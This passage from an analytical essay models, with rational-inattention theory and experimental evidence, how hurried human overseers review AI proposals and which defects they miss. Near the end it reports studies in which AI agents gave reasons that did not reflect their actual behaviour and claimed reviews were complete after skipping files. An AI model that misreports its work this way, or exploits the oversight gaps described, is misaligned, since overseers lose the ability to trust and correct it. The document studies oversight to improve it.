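| 70 | 78% | 33% | 72% | 71 |
| 95 | 78% | 28% | 75% | 86 |

*Choice frequencies from Dean and Neligh; λ follows from the formula above.*

The model assumes that λ is constant, but it rises twelvefold across the rows. Someone with a λ of 7 would be right 99.7% of the time at 40 points, but the students were right 71% of the time. Their accuracy rose far more slowly with the reward than the model implies. Dean and Neligh acknowledge that averaging over people with different information costs exaggerates the gap, but they found the same pattern within individuals. In 221 comparisons between two reward levels for the same student, accuracy rose significantly more slowly than the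 model implies 66 times and significantly faster 8 times. Dean and Neligh also reject a cost proportional to mutual information in the published version (2023).

A larger experiment from 2025 had similar results. Dasaratha and He (2026), in *Attention and Social Learning*, asked 600 people online whether a grid of 225 balls had more orange or more purple ones. The split was always 115 to 110. People paid $0.05 per correct answer were right 63% of the time, and those paid $1.25 were right 69%. The implied λ is about $0.09 in the low-paid group and $1.56 in the high-paid group, which is about 17 times as large for a reward 25 times as large.

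Predictions of how an overseer responds to higher stakes are therefore doubtful if they assume that each unit of information always takes the same effort to acquire. In the earlier example, the overseer read nothing at first, but caught 94% of the defects when a correct verdict became worth 2.5 times as much. If real overseers respond like these participants, they will improve much less.

The method can still describe an overseer at her current stakes. In the example where 10% of proposals are defective and a correct verdict is worth 1, suppose an auditor determines which of 1,000 past proposals were defective and finds that the overseer rejected 26 of the 100 defective ones and 2 of the 900 sound ones. Her odds of rejection were 26 to 74 for defective proposals and 2 to 898 for sound ones. The odds ratio is 158 and its natural logarithm is 5.06, so λ is 2/5.06, or about 0.40.

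This estimate relies heavily on the two sound proposals she rejected. If she had rejected one, it would have been 0.35, and if she had rejected four, it would have been 0.46, which is high enough that under the model she would not read at all. The auditor could instead use her overall accuracy of 924 right and 76 wrong, which also gives 0.40 and depends much less on a few cases. But this calculation assumes that she chose her overall rejection rate optimally, which the odds ratio does not require. If she had approved everything, he could conclude only that her λ was at least 0.455, the level at which reading stops being worthwhile.

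When the two mistakes cost different amounts, the sum of the two stakes replaces 2s. With payoffs of $100 for approving a sound proposal and −$500 for approving a defective one, that sum is $600. The auditor should use the stakes as the overseer feels them, which may be much smaller than what the company stands to lose.

### When one state becomes rare

Dean and Neligh's third experiment most closely resembles the situation of someone overseeing an AI that makes fewer and fewer mistakes. They told 54 students that a screen would show either 47 red balls (state 1) or 53 (state 2), and paid $10 for choosing the action that matched the state. Across four sets of 50 rounds, the probability of state 1 was 50%, 60%, 75% or 85%. If state 1 represents a sound proposal and state 2 a defective one, the students missed a larger share of defects when defects were rarer.

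| Probability of state 2 | Share of state 2 missed | False alarms in state 1 | Correct choices | Correct if they had always assumed state 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 29% | 23% | 74% | 50% |
| 40% | 38% | 12% | 78% | 60% |
| 25% | 40% | 10% | 83% | 75% |
| 15% | 51% | 9% | 85% | 85% |

*The last two columns follow from the choice frequencies in Dean and Neligh.*

At 15% the students still looked, but on average they gained nothing by it. When they chose the action for state 2, they were right only about half the time, so they would have done as well by assuming state 1 every time. They barely met the condition that each choice is the best one given what was learned, and 11% of them violated it significantly, compared with 2% or fewer at the other three probabilities. The students did not show base rate neglect, which is psychologists' term for ignoring the prior.

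In the earlier calculation for an overseer with λ = 0.4, halving the defect rate let more defects through, but that hardly happened here. Missed cases per thousand rounds rose from about 145 in the first row to 150 in the second, then fell to 100 and about 75. The students became less careful, but not enough to cancel out the drop in cases to catch.

The experiment also tested the prediction that a person's posteriors stay the same as long as the prior lies between them, and that the person stops looking once it doesn't. For example, if a student is right 70% of the time when she chooses the action for state 1 and the states are equally likely, she should always assume state 1 when its probability rises to 75%. Only about 30% of the students who should have stopped looking did so, though this was more than the 0% to 13% who always assumed state 1 when they should have kept looking. For those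 who should have kept looking, Dean and Neligh compared posteriors in six cases and found a significant difference in one. These results may understate how well the prediction holds, because some displays may have been easier than others, which would tempt people to keep looking. An overseer who knows that defects are rare may likewise read for longer than the model implies.

The results of the fourth experiment, with 23 students, fit the mutual information model less well. The number of red balls varied around 50, for instance from 41 to 60, but the payoff depended only on whether it was above 50. With a mutual information cost, mistakes should be as common at 51 as at 60, because the payoffs are identical. Instead, each ball further from 50 raised the chance of a correct answer by about 3 percentage points. Economists have responded by proposing costs that depend on how similar two states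 are.

### One person's cost curve

Dewan and Neligh (2019), in *Estimating Information Cost Functions in Models of Rational Inattention*, used a hundred reward levels, compared with Dean and Neligh's four, which let them trace how each person's accuracy changed with the reward. Their 81 subjects judged whether a screen had 38, 39, 40, 41 or 42 dots, for rewards of 1 to 100 points towards a prize of $10 or $20.

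A subject who is right with probability P for a reward r chooses P to maximise rP − C(P), where C is the cost of reaching that accuracy. If C is smooth and each further improvement costs more than the last, she stops at the point where the cost of a little more accuracy equals the reward:

C′(P) = r

The reward at which she reaches a given accuracy therefore shows what a little more accuracy would cost her at that level. The researchers can add up these marginal costs to recover the whole cost curve, apart from a constant.

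Over 85% of the subjects behaved consistently with some cost of attention, but only just over half became more accurate as the reward rose. Many of the subjects counted as consistent therefore did not respond to the reward. Among those who did respond, about a third made choices consistent with a smooth cost of attention.

Dewan and Neligh then looked for the cost function that best fitted each subject who responded to the reward. For about two thirds of them, it was either mutual information or Tsallis entropy, a generalisation of it. A fixed cost fitted about a quarter better. Someone with a fixed cost either looks properly or doesn't look at all, so their accuracy jumps at a certain reward. The remaining seventh or so fitted a model in which reducing normally distributed noise is costly. Mutual information thus does better here than in Dean and Neligh's experiments, at least among responsive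 subjects.

If overseers differ in the same way, a modest bonus will have no effect on some of them. Others will improve gradually as the bonus grows, and a few will start reading properly once it reaches a certain size. Using a single λ for a whole department would hide these differences.

### Employers and landlords

Plenty of evidence from outside the laboratory shows that people overlook things. Raj Chetty and co-authors showed in 2009 that shoppers react too little to sales taxes that the displayed price leaves out. Dasaratha and He cite a 2025 study by Sundar and co-authors in which only 25% of the Facebook users who re-shared a post with a link clicked on the link first. Such findings don't establish that people choose sensibly what to overlook.

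A field experiment by Vojtěch Bartoš and co-authors, published in 2016, comes closer to testing this. They sent job and housing applications in the Czech Republic from fictitious people whose names sounded white, Asian or Roma. Dean's 2017 lecture *Rational Inattention* sets out the theory behind the experiment, in which an employer or landlord sees the name first, forms a prior from her beliefs about the group, and decides how carefully to read the rest.

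Suppose an employer hires anyone whose expected value to her is above zero, and that reading an application moves her estimate up or down by 2. She rates the average applicant from one group at −1 and from another at −3. A good application raises her estimate to +1 for someone in the first group, whom she then hires, but only to −1 for someone in the second. Reading applications from the second group therefore cannot change her decision, so she doesn't read them and hires no one from that group.

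A landlord usually accepts the average applicant. Suppose she rates one group at +3 and the other at +1, and a bad application lowers an applicant's rating by 2. Someone in the higher-rated group would still be at +1, so she accepts that group's members without reading their applications. Someone in the lower-rated group would fall to −1, so she reads that group's applications closely and rejects some. The lower-rated group now gets more attention, and again fares worse than it would with equal attention.

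Dean and Neligh describe the results as support for rational inattention in both markets, although Bartoš and co-authors did not design the experiment to test the Caplin–Dean conditions. An overseer who approves proposals by default is in the landlord's position. The theory implies that she will read a proposal more closely when it comes from an AI with a worse record, provided she still approves that AI's proposals by default.

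Other researchers give people a piece of information and measure how much their beliefs change. The size of that change is hard to interpret. According to *Estimating a Rational Inattention Discrete Choice Model*, Maćkowiak and Wiederholt showed in 2026 that stronger incentives to be informed can make it larger or smaller. People with a lot at stake may have learned the information before the experiment, in which case it changes their beliefs less. If nobody has learned anything beforehand, people with more at stake pay more attention during the experiment, and their beliefs change more.

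### Whether choosing what to attend to is too hard

Dean's lecture gives a more concrete version of the as-if reply to the objection that people can hardly work out how best to use their attention. Ordinary ways of finding things out have the same effect as picking a signal from a menu of probability distributions, which nobody does. A teacher who surveys a class of 50 about a new course can get 51 results, from no students liking it to all 50. Each result has one probability if the course is good and another if it is bad. She therefore chooses a signal when she decides to run the survey, without thinking of it as one.

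In simple tasks, people seem to need little practice to adjust their attention in the right direction. Dasaratha and He gave their 600 participants no feedback between grids, yet those paid more were more accurate. Dean and Neligh's students were most accurate in the first block of the second experiment. Leaving that block out raised the share of students with no significant violation from 81% to 88%.

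The objection has more force when a person has to plan around someone else's attention. Dasaratha and He asked another 393 people to study a grid, then showed them an earlier participant's guess before they made a final guess of their own. They knew in advance that they would see this guess, and whether the earlier participant had earned $0.05 or $1.25 per correct answer. A correct final guess earned them $0.50. They should have studied the grid at least as carefully when the earlier participant was badly paid, because that person's guess was less reliable, but they spent significantly less time on the grid. Habit may explain part of the difference, since those who saw a badly paid person's guess had just done two practice grids at the low rate.

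Participants also combined the two sources of information in a way the theory rules out for posterior-separable costs, a wide family that includes mutual information. These costs equal the expected fall in some measure of uncertainty. Under them, a participant should either skip the grid and copy the other person or study it closely enough to overrule him, because studying it is wasted effort if she will follow him when they disagree. Yet 20% of those who spent at least ten seconds counting changed their guess when the other person's contradicted it.

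Many participants did not understand how pay affects accuracy. Only 55% expected the better-paid people to be more accurate. On average, participants estimated accuracy at 57% for the low-paid group and 60% for the high-paid group, but the true figures were 63% and 69%. Participants who did better on the grids were more likely to trust the better-paid person's guess, but those who spent longer on the grids were not. This suggests that participants were limited more by ability than by effort, which is consistent with the objection.

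Defenders of the theory could answer that the participants had only ten rounds of this task and might have learned with more. But researchers can hardly use such experiments to measure how much worse the theory fits new, one-off decisions, because they need many repetitions of the same problem to estimate a person's choice probabilities.

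## Deadlines, and errors that are hard to tell apart

The examples so far assume that the effort of absorbing a bit stays the same however many bits the overseer has already absorbed, and that it doesn't depend on what the bit is about. Both assumptions are doubtful for someone with a deadline. She can't take longer when more proposals arrive, and a subtle error takes more work to find than an obvious one, even if both should lead her to reject the proposal.

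### A longer queue in the same time

An overseer with a deadline has a fixed budget of attention for her whole queue. Maćkowiak and colleagues note that the logit formula still holds under a budget, with λ as the shadow price of attention, which is the value to her of one more unit. The shadow price rises as the queue gets longer.

In the earlier example, 10% of proposals are defective, a correct verdict is worth 1 and λ is 0.4 per nat. The overseer absorbs 0.08 bits per proposal, or about 82 bits for 1,000 proposals, and catches 26% of the defects. Now suppose she can absorb at most 82 bits before the deadline and the AI sends her 2,000 proposals. That leaves 0.04 bits for each. In the model, she absorbs this amount when λ is 0.43, and she catches 14% of the defects.

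| Proposals in the queue | Bits per proposal | Shadow price (λ, per nat) | Share of defects caught | Defects caught | Defects missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.16 | 0.35 | 48% | 24 | 26 |
| 1,000 | 0.08 | 0.40 | 26% | 26 | 74 |
| 2,000 | 0.04 | 0.43 | 14% | 28 | 172 |
| 4,000 | 0.02 | 0.44 | 7% | 28 | 372 |

*Calculated for a budget of about 82 bits and a defect rate of 10%.*

She catches roughly the same number of defects however long the queue is, so she misses nearly all the additional ones. Even with an endless queue, she would catch only about 29. If the price were instead constant at 0.4, she would take in twice as much information in total and catch 53 of the 200 defects in the longer queue.

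The shadow price λ rises by only 7% when the queue grows from 1,000 to 2,000, but her detection rate almost halves. This is because λ is already close to 0.455, the level at which she would stop reading, and near that level a small change in λ has a large effect on detection.

She could also read 1,000 of the 2,000 proposals as before and approve the rest unread. She would then catch 26 defects instead of 28, so she gains very little by spreading her attention over the whole queue. The calculation leaves out the effort she has to put into understanding a document before she can learn anything about its defects. Including that effort could easily make reading half the queue properly the better plan.

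Experiments have mostly found evidence against a fixed limit on attention, but Dean and Neligh's students could spend as long as they liked on each screen, which an overseer with proposals due at five o'clock can't do. If attention takes more effort as she tires, rather than running out at a fixed point, doubling the queue would lower detection to between 14% and 26%.

### Deriving the cost from time

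A deadline limits time, so applying the theory to a hurried reader requires a link between time and information. Sequential sampling, which the statistician Abraham Wald analysed in the 1940s, provides one. The decision maker gathers evidence piece by piece and stops when she is sure enough.

Suppose a proposal is equally likely to be sound or defective, and the overseer makes a series of small independent checks, each correct 60% of the time. If she stops when one verdict is ahead by two checks, she is right 69% of the time and needs about 4 checks on average. If she waits for a lead of four, she is right 84% of the time and needs about 13. With a lead of eight, she is right 96% of the time and needs about 37. This calculation gives the time needed for each level of accuracy without any assumption about entropy.

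Stephen Morris and Philipp Strack carried out this derivation in continuous time. In their model, as described in *The Cost of Information* (Pomatto, Strack and Tamuz, 2018), a decision maker watches a noisy stream of evidence whose average direction depends on the state, and she loses utility in proportion to the time she expects to spend watching. She can choose only when to stop, which restricts what she can learn when there are more than two states.

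Hébert and Woodford's *Rational Inattention and Sequential Information Sampling* studies a person who gathers evidence optimally over time. In a broad class of cases, her choice probabilities are the same as if she had solved a single problem with a particular cost of information. Mutual information is only one of the costs that can be justified this way.

To see how a process spread over time can have such a simple cost, let G be any measure of uncertainty, and suppose that each minute of reading costs an amount proportional to the expected fall in G. The fall in the first minute plus the expected fall in the second equals the expected fall over both. The total is therefore

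λ [G(prior) − Σ P(s) G(posterior after s)]

where s runs over the results she may end up with. Only her first and last beliefs matter, and the order in which she learned things does not. Costs of this form are the posterior-separable costs, and mutual information is the case in which G is entropy.

Other choices of G can fit the evidence better. Dean and Neligh's students improved much more slowly as rewards rose than mutual information implies. *Neighborhood-Based Information Costs* (Hébert and Woodford, 2020) reports that a much more sharply curved measure, from a family called generalised entropy, fits those data best. To raise accuracy from 67% to 75%, the reward must be about 1.6 times as large under mutual information and about 28 times as large under the best-fitting measure. The students made that improvement when their reward rose 19-fold.

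*Attention Elasticities and Invariant Information Costs* (Csaba, 2021) relates the problem to the logit formula. With a mutual-information cost, adding a given amount to the payoff difference between two actions changes the posterior odds by the same proportion, whether the difference started at $1 or $1 million. Csaba proposes a cost function that lets this effect vary and is not posterior-separable.

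The workload calculation hardly changes if the budget is in minutes instead of bits. Suppose the overseer gathers evidence as in Wald's model, has the same expected total time however long the queue is, and catches 26% of defects in a queue of 1,000 proposals. With 2,000 proposals, she catches about 14%, as with the budget in bits.

These models assume that the overseer can keep checking until she is sure enough, so a strict deadline for each proposal is harder to fit into them. In the example with small checks, an overseer who wants a lead of four needs about 13 checks on average, but sometimes many more. If she has time for only 13, she will still be undecided in 38% of cases and will have to give a verdict anyway.

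Time pressure may also affect which evidence she looks for. *Rational Inattention when Decisions Take Time* (Hébert and Woodford, 2023) gives conditions under which a person's beliefs shift gradually and others under which they change in large jumps. Pomatto and colleagues cite work by Weijie Zhong in which someone who values later payoffs less than earlier ones does best with evidence that produces such jumps. A test that occasionally fails outright would give an overseer this kind of evidence, while reading forty pages would shift her beliefs gradually.

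### Telling similar states apart

Mutual information depends on how probable the states are, but not on what they are. If two states are equally likely, finding out which one holds takes one bit, whether they are 49 and 51 red balls or 10 and 90, even though people find the first pair harder to tell apart.

Dean and Neligh's students made fewer mistakes as the number of red balls moved further from 50. In experiments where people judge whether a quantity is above a threshold, the probability of answering "above" rises gradually, along an S-shaped curve, as the quantity passes the threshold. Hébert and Woodford point out that similar errors occur with written numbers. People who have to say quickly whether a two-digit number is larger than 65 are slower and make more mistakes when the number is close to 65, and the first digit alone does not explain this. Similarity may therefore matter to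 someone reading numbers in a report as well as to someone looking at dots.

Hébert and Woodford represent similarity by grouping states into neighbourhoods, which are sets of states that are hard to tell apart. A state can belong to several neighbourhoods. If q is a person's belief, the cost of learning is the expected rise in

H(q) = Σ q̄ᵢ Hᵢ(qᵢ)

where q̄ᵢ is the probability that the state is in neighbourhood i, and Hᵢ measures how sharply her beliefs separate the states inside it. If all the states share one neighbourhood and Hᵢ is the negative of entropy, the result is mutual information.

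For a number of balls, each neighbourhood can be a pair of adjacent numbers, such as 49 and 50. Behaving very differently at 49 and 50 is then costly, because it requires separating two states in the same neighbourhood. The person does better to let her probability of answering "above" rise gradually, which produces the S-shaped curve. If the states form a continuous line, the cost is proportional to the average over x of

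Σ P′(a|x)² / P(a|x)

where the sum runs over the actions and P′(a|x) is how fast the probability of action a changes with the state. Statisticians call this quantity Fisher information.

Pomatto and colleagues start instead from how costs should add up. They assume that two independent pieces of evidence cost the sum of their separate costs, and that a procedure with a 50% chance of producing evidence costs half as much as one that always does. They also assume that equally informative procedures cost the same, and add a technical condition on continuity. Only one kind of cost satisfies all of this:

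C = Σ βᵢⱼ D(i, j)

Here D(i, j) is the expected log-likelihood ratio, which measures how strongly the evidence favours state i over state j on average when i is true. The coefficient βᵢⱼ measures how hard it is to produce such evidence. For numerical states, Pomatto and colleagues set βᵢⱼ proportional to 1/(i − j)², so doubling the gap between two states divides it by four.

Suppose a person wants to be right 90% of the time about which of two equally likely states is true. Under mutual information she needs 0.53 bits, whatever the states are. The log-likelihood-ratio cost is inversely proportional to the square of the gap between the states. The cost of telling 49 balls from 51 is therefore 1,600 times that of telling 10 from 90, because the gap is 2 instead of 80. The same rule applies to noisy measurements, so detecting a difference one fortieth as large takes 1,600 times as many measurements.

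The two costs also treat certainty differently. Pomatto and colleagues consider tossing a coin to learn which side it lands on 80% of the time. Under mutual information, an endless series of tosses costs only 3.6 times as much as one toss, because it cannot reveal more than one bit. Under their log-likelihood-ratio cost, a hundred tosses cost a hundred times as much as one. In the example with small checks, the average number of checks at each level of accuracy is exactly proportional to the log-likelihood-ratio cost.

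βᵢⱼ and βⱼᵢ can differ, so confirming a claim may be harder than refuting it. One black swan refutes the claim that all swans are white, but no single sighting confirms it. An overseer is in a similar position, since one failed test can show that a proposal is defective while no single test can show that it is sound. Pomatto and colleagues compare a procedure that has a small chance of refuting a claim with one that has the same small chance of confirming it. With their coefficients and a 1% chance, the confirming procedure costs nearly four times as much. Mutual information makes the two equally costly if the claim is as likely to be true as false.

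Mutual information, neighbourhood-based costs and the log-likelihood-ratio cost are all posterior-separable, according to *Predicting Choice from Information Costs* (2022). However, the log-likelihood-ratio cost uses a measure of uncertainty that depends on the prior.

### Fluent answers with subtle errors

These models suggest that a fluent AI answer with a subtle error takes more attention to check than the standard model implies. This is an inference, because the evidence on similarity comes from experiments with balls, moving dots and two-digit numbers, not from people reviewing AI output.

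Suppose one defective proposal omits the section on data storage, and another is complete and well written but has one reversed comparison in its code. An overseer loses the same amount by approving either. If the effort of checking depends only on mutual information, she should catch both kinds of defect equally often. If it also depends on how similar the proposals look, she will catch most of the missing sections but few of the reversed comparisons, because a proposal with a reversed comparison looks almost the same as a sound one.

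Engh (2025) similarly points out in *Rational Inattention to States and Choice Characteristics* that, for advice on health insurance, the standard cost function depends on how much the final recommendation reveals, not on how much work went into learning about the policies and the customer's health. It would also leave out the work of an overseer who has to rerun a calculation to reach a one-word verdict.

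An auditor who tests the overseer by planting crude errors would therefore overestimate how many subtle errors the overseer catches. If a new version of the AI made fewer crude errors but just as many subtle ones, the share of errors she catches would fall even if she read as carefully as before.

This effect is hard to quantify. Balls lie on a numerical scale, but there is no agreed distance between a sound argument and a slightly flawed one. In Hébert and Woodford's model, the economist has to decide which states are neighbours. Applying the model to an overseer would mean finding out which defects people confuse with sound work.

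The appropriate cost function also depends on whether someone is producing information or processing information that already exists. Pomatto and colleagues intend theirs for the first, whereas Sims was concerned with the second. In their example, measuring whether a country's GDP per person is an even number of dollars is thousands of times as costly as measuring whether it is above $50,000. But once the figure is in a newspaper, its last digit is as easy to read as its first. An overseer has to discover an error that the proposal doesn't mention, so the standard model is a poor guide to how much effort finding it takes.

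### The case for entropy

Hébert and Woodford doubt that theorems about communication channels justify using mutual information to describe how people allocate attention. Maćkowiak and colleagues agree that entropy isn't universally valid, but defend it as a benchmark. The main theoretical support for entropy comes from optimal coding. Matějka and McKay draw on the same idea when they use efficient yes-or-no questions to motivate it.

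Entropy also assumes that learning the state directly gives the same total information as first learning which group of states it belongs to and then which member of that group it is. This requires that the decision maker can learn about the group without learning anything more about its members. Someone counting balls one by one cannot do that. But if she can ask a person who knows which colour is more common, a 49–51 split is as easy to judge as a 10–90 split. Entropy therefore fits best when readers can ask their own questions, or when a document is organised so that they know where to look.

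An entropy cost fits people's behavior worse when they have to search. Maćkowiak and colleagues mention a 1977 experiment by Shaw and Shaw in which people made more errors when a signal appeared in an unusual place. With an entropy cost, the place should not have mattered. An overseer may similarly miss a warning because it is in an appendix she rarely opens.

Entropy is also easy to work with because it gives the logit formula and makes normally distributed signals optimal in problems like the manager's pricing decision. Hébert and Woodford show that normal signals are also optimal in such problems under their Fisher-information cost, although the amount of attention differs. The cost of a normal signal rises in proportion to its precision under their measure, but with the logarithm of its precision under mutual information.

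Many qualitative results do not depend on entropy. Under most information cost functions, people pay more attention when the stakes are higher or when paying attention is easier. Maćkowiak and colleagues expect people to favour the more important facts under any reasonable cost function. An overseer may also still approve without reading, since Hébert and Woodford find that, under their cost function, someone choosing between two actions may always take the same one. The exact detection rates and the levels of λ at which the overseer stops reading do depend on entropy.

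The choice of information cost can also matter when people's decisions affect one another. In models of speculative attacks on a currency, each investor wants to attack only if enough others will. If the cost is based on mutual information, investors can distinguish sharply between reserves just above and just below almost any threshold, so many thresholds can be equilibria. Hébert and Woodford show that when nearby levels of reserves are hard to tell apart, there is only one equilibrium threshold under mild conditions.

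## What a hurried overseer takes in from an AI's output

An AI system that proposes a change usually delivers a recommendation, its reasons, some caveats, a log of the steps it took, and perhaps a confidence figure. An overseer with ten minutes cannot read all of this. Rational inattention predicts which parts she will read, and several groups of researchers have watched or interviewed people who review AI output. They recorded mistakes, time spent and habits rather than how many bits of information reviewers took in, so their findings allow only a rough comparison with the theory.

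### What each part is worth to her

If an overseer can only approve or reject, a part of the AI's output is useful to her only if it might change her decision. The recommendation takes a few seconds to read and bears directly on that decision. After reading it, she should read another part only if that part might change her mind. Suppose the AI recommends approval and gives five reasons. If all five are sound, she will still approve, so reading them is useful only if she might find a bad one.

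With the earlier payoffs of $100 for approving a sound proposal and −$500 for approving a defective one, she should reject only if the chance of a defect exceeds one in six. Suppose she puts that chance at 5% after reading the recommendation, and a caveat about an untested browser would raise it to 12%. She would still approve, so that caveat alone is no use to her, however accurate it is. Two independent caveats of that strength would raise the chance to 26%, and she would reject. She may therefore benefit from noticing how many caveats there are, even if no single one is worth studying.

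The same caveat can become useful if the overseer has a third option. Suppose she can also order a test that costs $30 and reveals any defect. When the chance of a defect is 5%, approving without the test is slightly better, with an expected payoff of $70 compared with $65. At 12%, testing is much better, with an expected payoff of $58 compared with $28. Being able to investigate therefore gives her a reason to read caveats she would otherwise skip.

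Some caveats don't help users make any decision. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) points out that providers of AI chat systems warn users that the system can make mistakes and advise them to check important information. The warning is the same whether an answer is right or wrong, so it contains no information about which answers to check.

A confidence figure is short, and an overseer can use it to decide where to read closely. Suppose the AI recommends approving 1,000 proposals, of which 100 are defective, a correct verdict is worth 1 and attention costs 0.4 per nat. Without a confidence figure, she catches 26 of the defects. Suppose instead that the AI accurately gives half of the proposals a 95% chance of being sound and the other half 85%. She approves the first half unread, which lets 25 defects through, but she reads the second half more closely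 and catches 40 of its 75 defects, so she does better overall. If the figures were wrong, they could instead steer her away from the defects.

The log, by contrast, is long, and most of its lines would look the same whether the work was sound or defective. The theory therefore predicts that the overseer will leave it unread unless something she can take in with little effort directs her to a particular line.

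The overseer should also check less as the AI becomes more reliable, until she stops altogether. High stakes should make her read more, but only if she can tell which proposals are important. Suppose each nat of information she takes in lowers her payoff by 0.5, and 10% of proposals are defective. A correct verdict is worth 2.5 on the one proposal in ten that concerns payments, and 1 on the rest.

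| How she learns the stakes | Defects caught in payment proposals | Defects caught in other proposals |
|---|---|---|
| A label shows them at no effort | 94% | 0% |
| She has to find them in the text, at the usual price per nat | 79% | 16% |
| She cannot find them out | 10% | 10% |

*Calculated from the mutual information model.*

The middle row is optimistic, because under a mutual information cost she can check directly whether a proposal has a serious defect. A real reader may have to read much of the document before she knows what the proposal could break, which would put her closer to the bottom row.

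### What developers read and what they skip

For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers who use software agents, which are AI systems that plan and carry out programming tasks. The developers rarely watched an agent at work, and most never chose to look at its reasoning. When they looked at a log, they skimmed it. Instead, they treated the agent's plan as a faithful account of what it had done and test results as proof that the code was correct. One explained that test results are easier to review than code.

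This is close to what the theory implies, since a plan and a set of test results are short and bear directly on whether to accept the work. But a plan can reveal a bad design and not a mistake made in carrying it out, and tests reveal only the faults their author thought of. Several developers recognised that relying on test results is only as good as the tests.

The developers also made checking easier by splitting large tasks into small pieces that they could test separately. One gave the same prompt to two agents and felt more confident when the answers agreed, though agreement is weak evidence if both agents tend to make the same mistakes. Asking for a correction made checking harder, because the agent might change other parts of the code too, so all of it needed another review.

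The developers paid more attention when the stakes were higher, provided the stakes were easy to see. Developers know whether they are working on an old system that other software depends on or on a prototype for a demonstration. One read and approved every line of code that would join a larger system, because colleagues made decisions that relied on knowing exactly how it worked. Another was happy to let an agent "run wild" on prototypes.

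The interviewees described their own habits, and 12 of the 17 worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers. The interviews show that experienced developers skip logs, but not how many defects they miss as a result.

The logs can contain the evidence a reviewer needs. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, used an AI model to analyse the complete records of 95 failed runs by teams of AI agents. The error typically occurred about a fifth of the way through. In 72% of the runs, evidence against the error appeared in the record before the run failed, and in 88% of those cases none of the agents acted on it. But the study covered only failed runs. If successful runs contain as many apparent contradictions, an overseer would learn little from finding one, and skipping the log could still be sensible.

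### Checks that could not find the defect

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, measured what people miss in code written by an AI agent. They gave 36 people with at least basic Python skills six short programming tasks each, and the agent wrote the code. Participants could hand in the code only after running a set of tests and getting a pass, but they knew the tests covered only basic functions. In two tasks the code was correct. In two it failed the tests, and a comment explained why. In the other two it had a silent defect: it passed the tests but broke one of the written requirements.

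In one task, the agent's code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them from a customer's bill. Rerunning the supplied example would not reveal the error, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should then be zero.

Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects for which there was a usable result.

| How far the participant got | Silent defects |
|---|---|
| Ran only the compulsory tests | 6 |
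| Made a general check, such as asking the agent to look over its code | 23 |
| Checked a particular requirement that had nothing to do with the defect | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect but did not recognise it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect but did not fix it | 4 |
| Fixed the defect | 28 |

*Arranged from the counts in Dissanayake and colleagues.*

In 29 of the 43 failures, the participant never looked into anything specific to the task. The theory readily explains this as a pass making them sure enough to stop, and one participant gave that reason. Another said the tasks felt low-stakes and so didn't seem to deserve much effort. But in nine failures the participant had already produced evidence of the defect, which a lack of attention explains less naturally.

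Participants rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 for 34 of the 43 defects they failed to fix. This does not by itself show overconfidence, because a reviewer who approves defective code has found nothing wrong with it and should be as confident as when she approves sound code after the same checks. She is overconfident if she is right less often than she believes. Assuming that participants left correct code intact, 43 of the 143 programs that had passed the tests from the start, or 30%, were still defective at the end. An average confidence above 4 looks too high for that defect rate, although a five-point rating does not translate into a probability.

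After the first three tasks, participants learned how well their solutions had done. They then fixed 51% of the silent defects in the second round, up from 28% in the first. They didn't check more often, but more of their checks concerned a particular requirement. The improvement fits rational inattention, which predicts that people will look harder after discovering that defects are more common than they thought. Practice may also have helped.

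Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came in the task right after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. Someone learning the agent's error rate from experience would not relax so quickly. If she started out thinking every error rate was equally likely, she would expect the next piece of code to be defective with probability two thirds after one failure, and one half after one failure and one success. She would still have good reason to check. The drop suggests that the failure startled people into checking and that the effect soon wore off. However, only six people contributed to the group of 11, and Dissanayake and colleagues call the result suggestive.

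They also recorded time and eye movements. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it, though they must have spent some of the extra time on the repair. When they fixed the defect, they spent 62% of the time not typing, compared with 43% in the other tasks, perhaps because they were reading or thinking. Overall, people's eyes came to rest less often per minute when they fixed the defect, but the 16 people who fixed one silent defect and missed the other rested their eyes more often in the task where they fixed it. The eye measures did not include which text people looked at, so they cannot show whether anyone skipped the agent's reasons.

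### Explanations that make checking easier

If people skip checks because checking takes effort, an explanation should help when it makes the AI's answer easier to check. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) tested this with mazes in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*. Participants had to say which of four exits was the real one, and a simulated AI that was right 80% of the time suggested an answer. Some participants saw only the suggestion. Others also saw the AI's route drawn on the maze, and the route went through a wall whenever the AI was wrong. The researchers measured overreliance, or how often people accept the AI's answer when it is wrong.

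In the first study, with 340 participants, people who saw only the AI's suggestion overrelied on it more often in medium-sized mazes than in small ones. A drawing of the route made no clear difference in either, but it reduced overreliance in the largest mazes, which take the most work to solve unaided. In a second study, some participants received the route as a list of directions, such as "left, up, right", which they had to trace through the maze. These directions contained the same information as the drawing but did no better than no explanation.

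A small exploratory study took the idea further by colouring the route blue from the point where it crossed a wall. None of the 15 people who saw this version accepted a wrong answer.

Most earlier studies found that explanations don't reduce overreliance. Vasconcelos and colleagues suggest that in those experiments checking the explanation took about as much effort as doing the task. By analogy, five pages of reasons for a software change may help an overseer as little as the list of directions did, while a note that points to the exact line to examine may help as the blue route did.

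The analogy holds only if the error is visible in the explanation. It always was in the mazes, because the researchers drew the routes that way. Mitchell and colleagues cite evidence that AI agents can give reasons that do not reflect what drove their actions. Wang and colleagues cite another study where, in 68% of runs, coding agents skipped files they had been told to review. In 80% of those runs, the agent claimed the review was complete or did not disclose the gap. A summary of such a review is easy to read, but even a careful reader could not tell from it which files were skipped.

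An explanation can also replace a check that the overseer would otherwise have made. Li, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Attribution and Persuasion*, model a person and an AI who disagree either because the AI has noticed something the person overlooked or because they interpret the same facts differently. When the AI shows what it based its recommendation on, the person can judge whether the recommendation seems sensible without gathering evidence of her own. When it shows only the recommendation, she can't do this, so she may investigate more, which can lead to a better decision.

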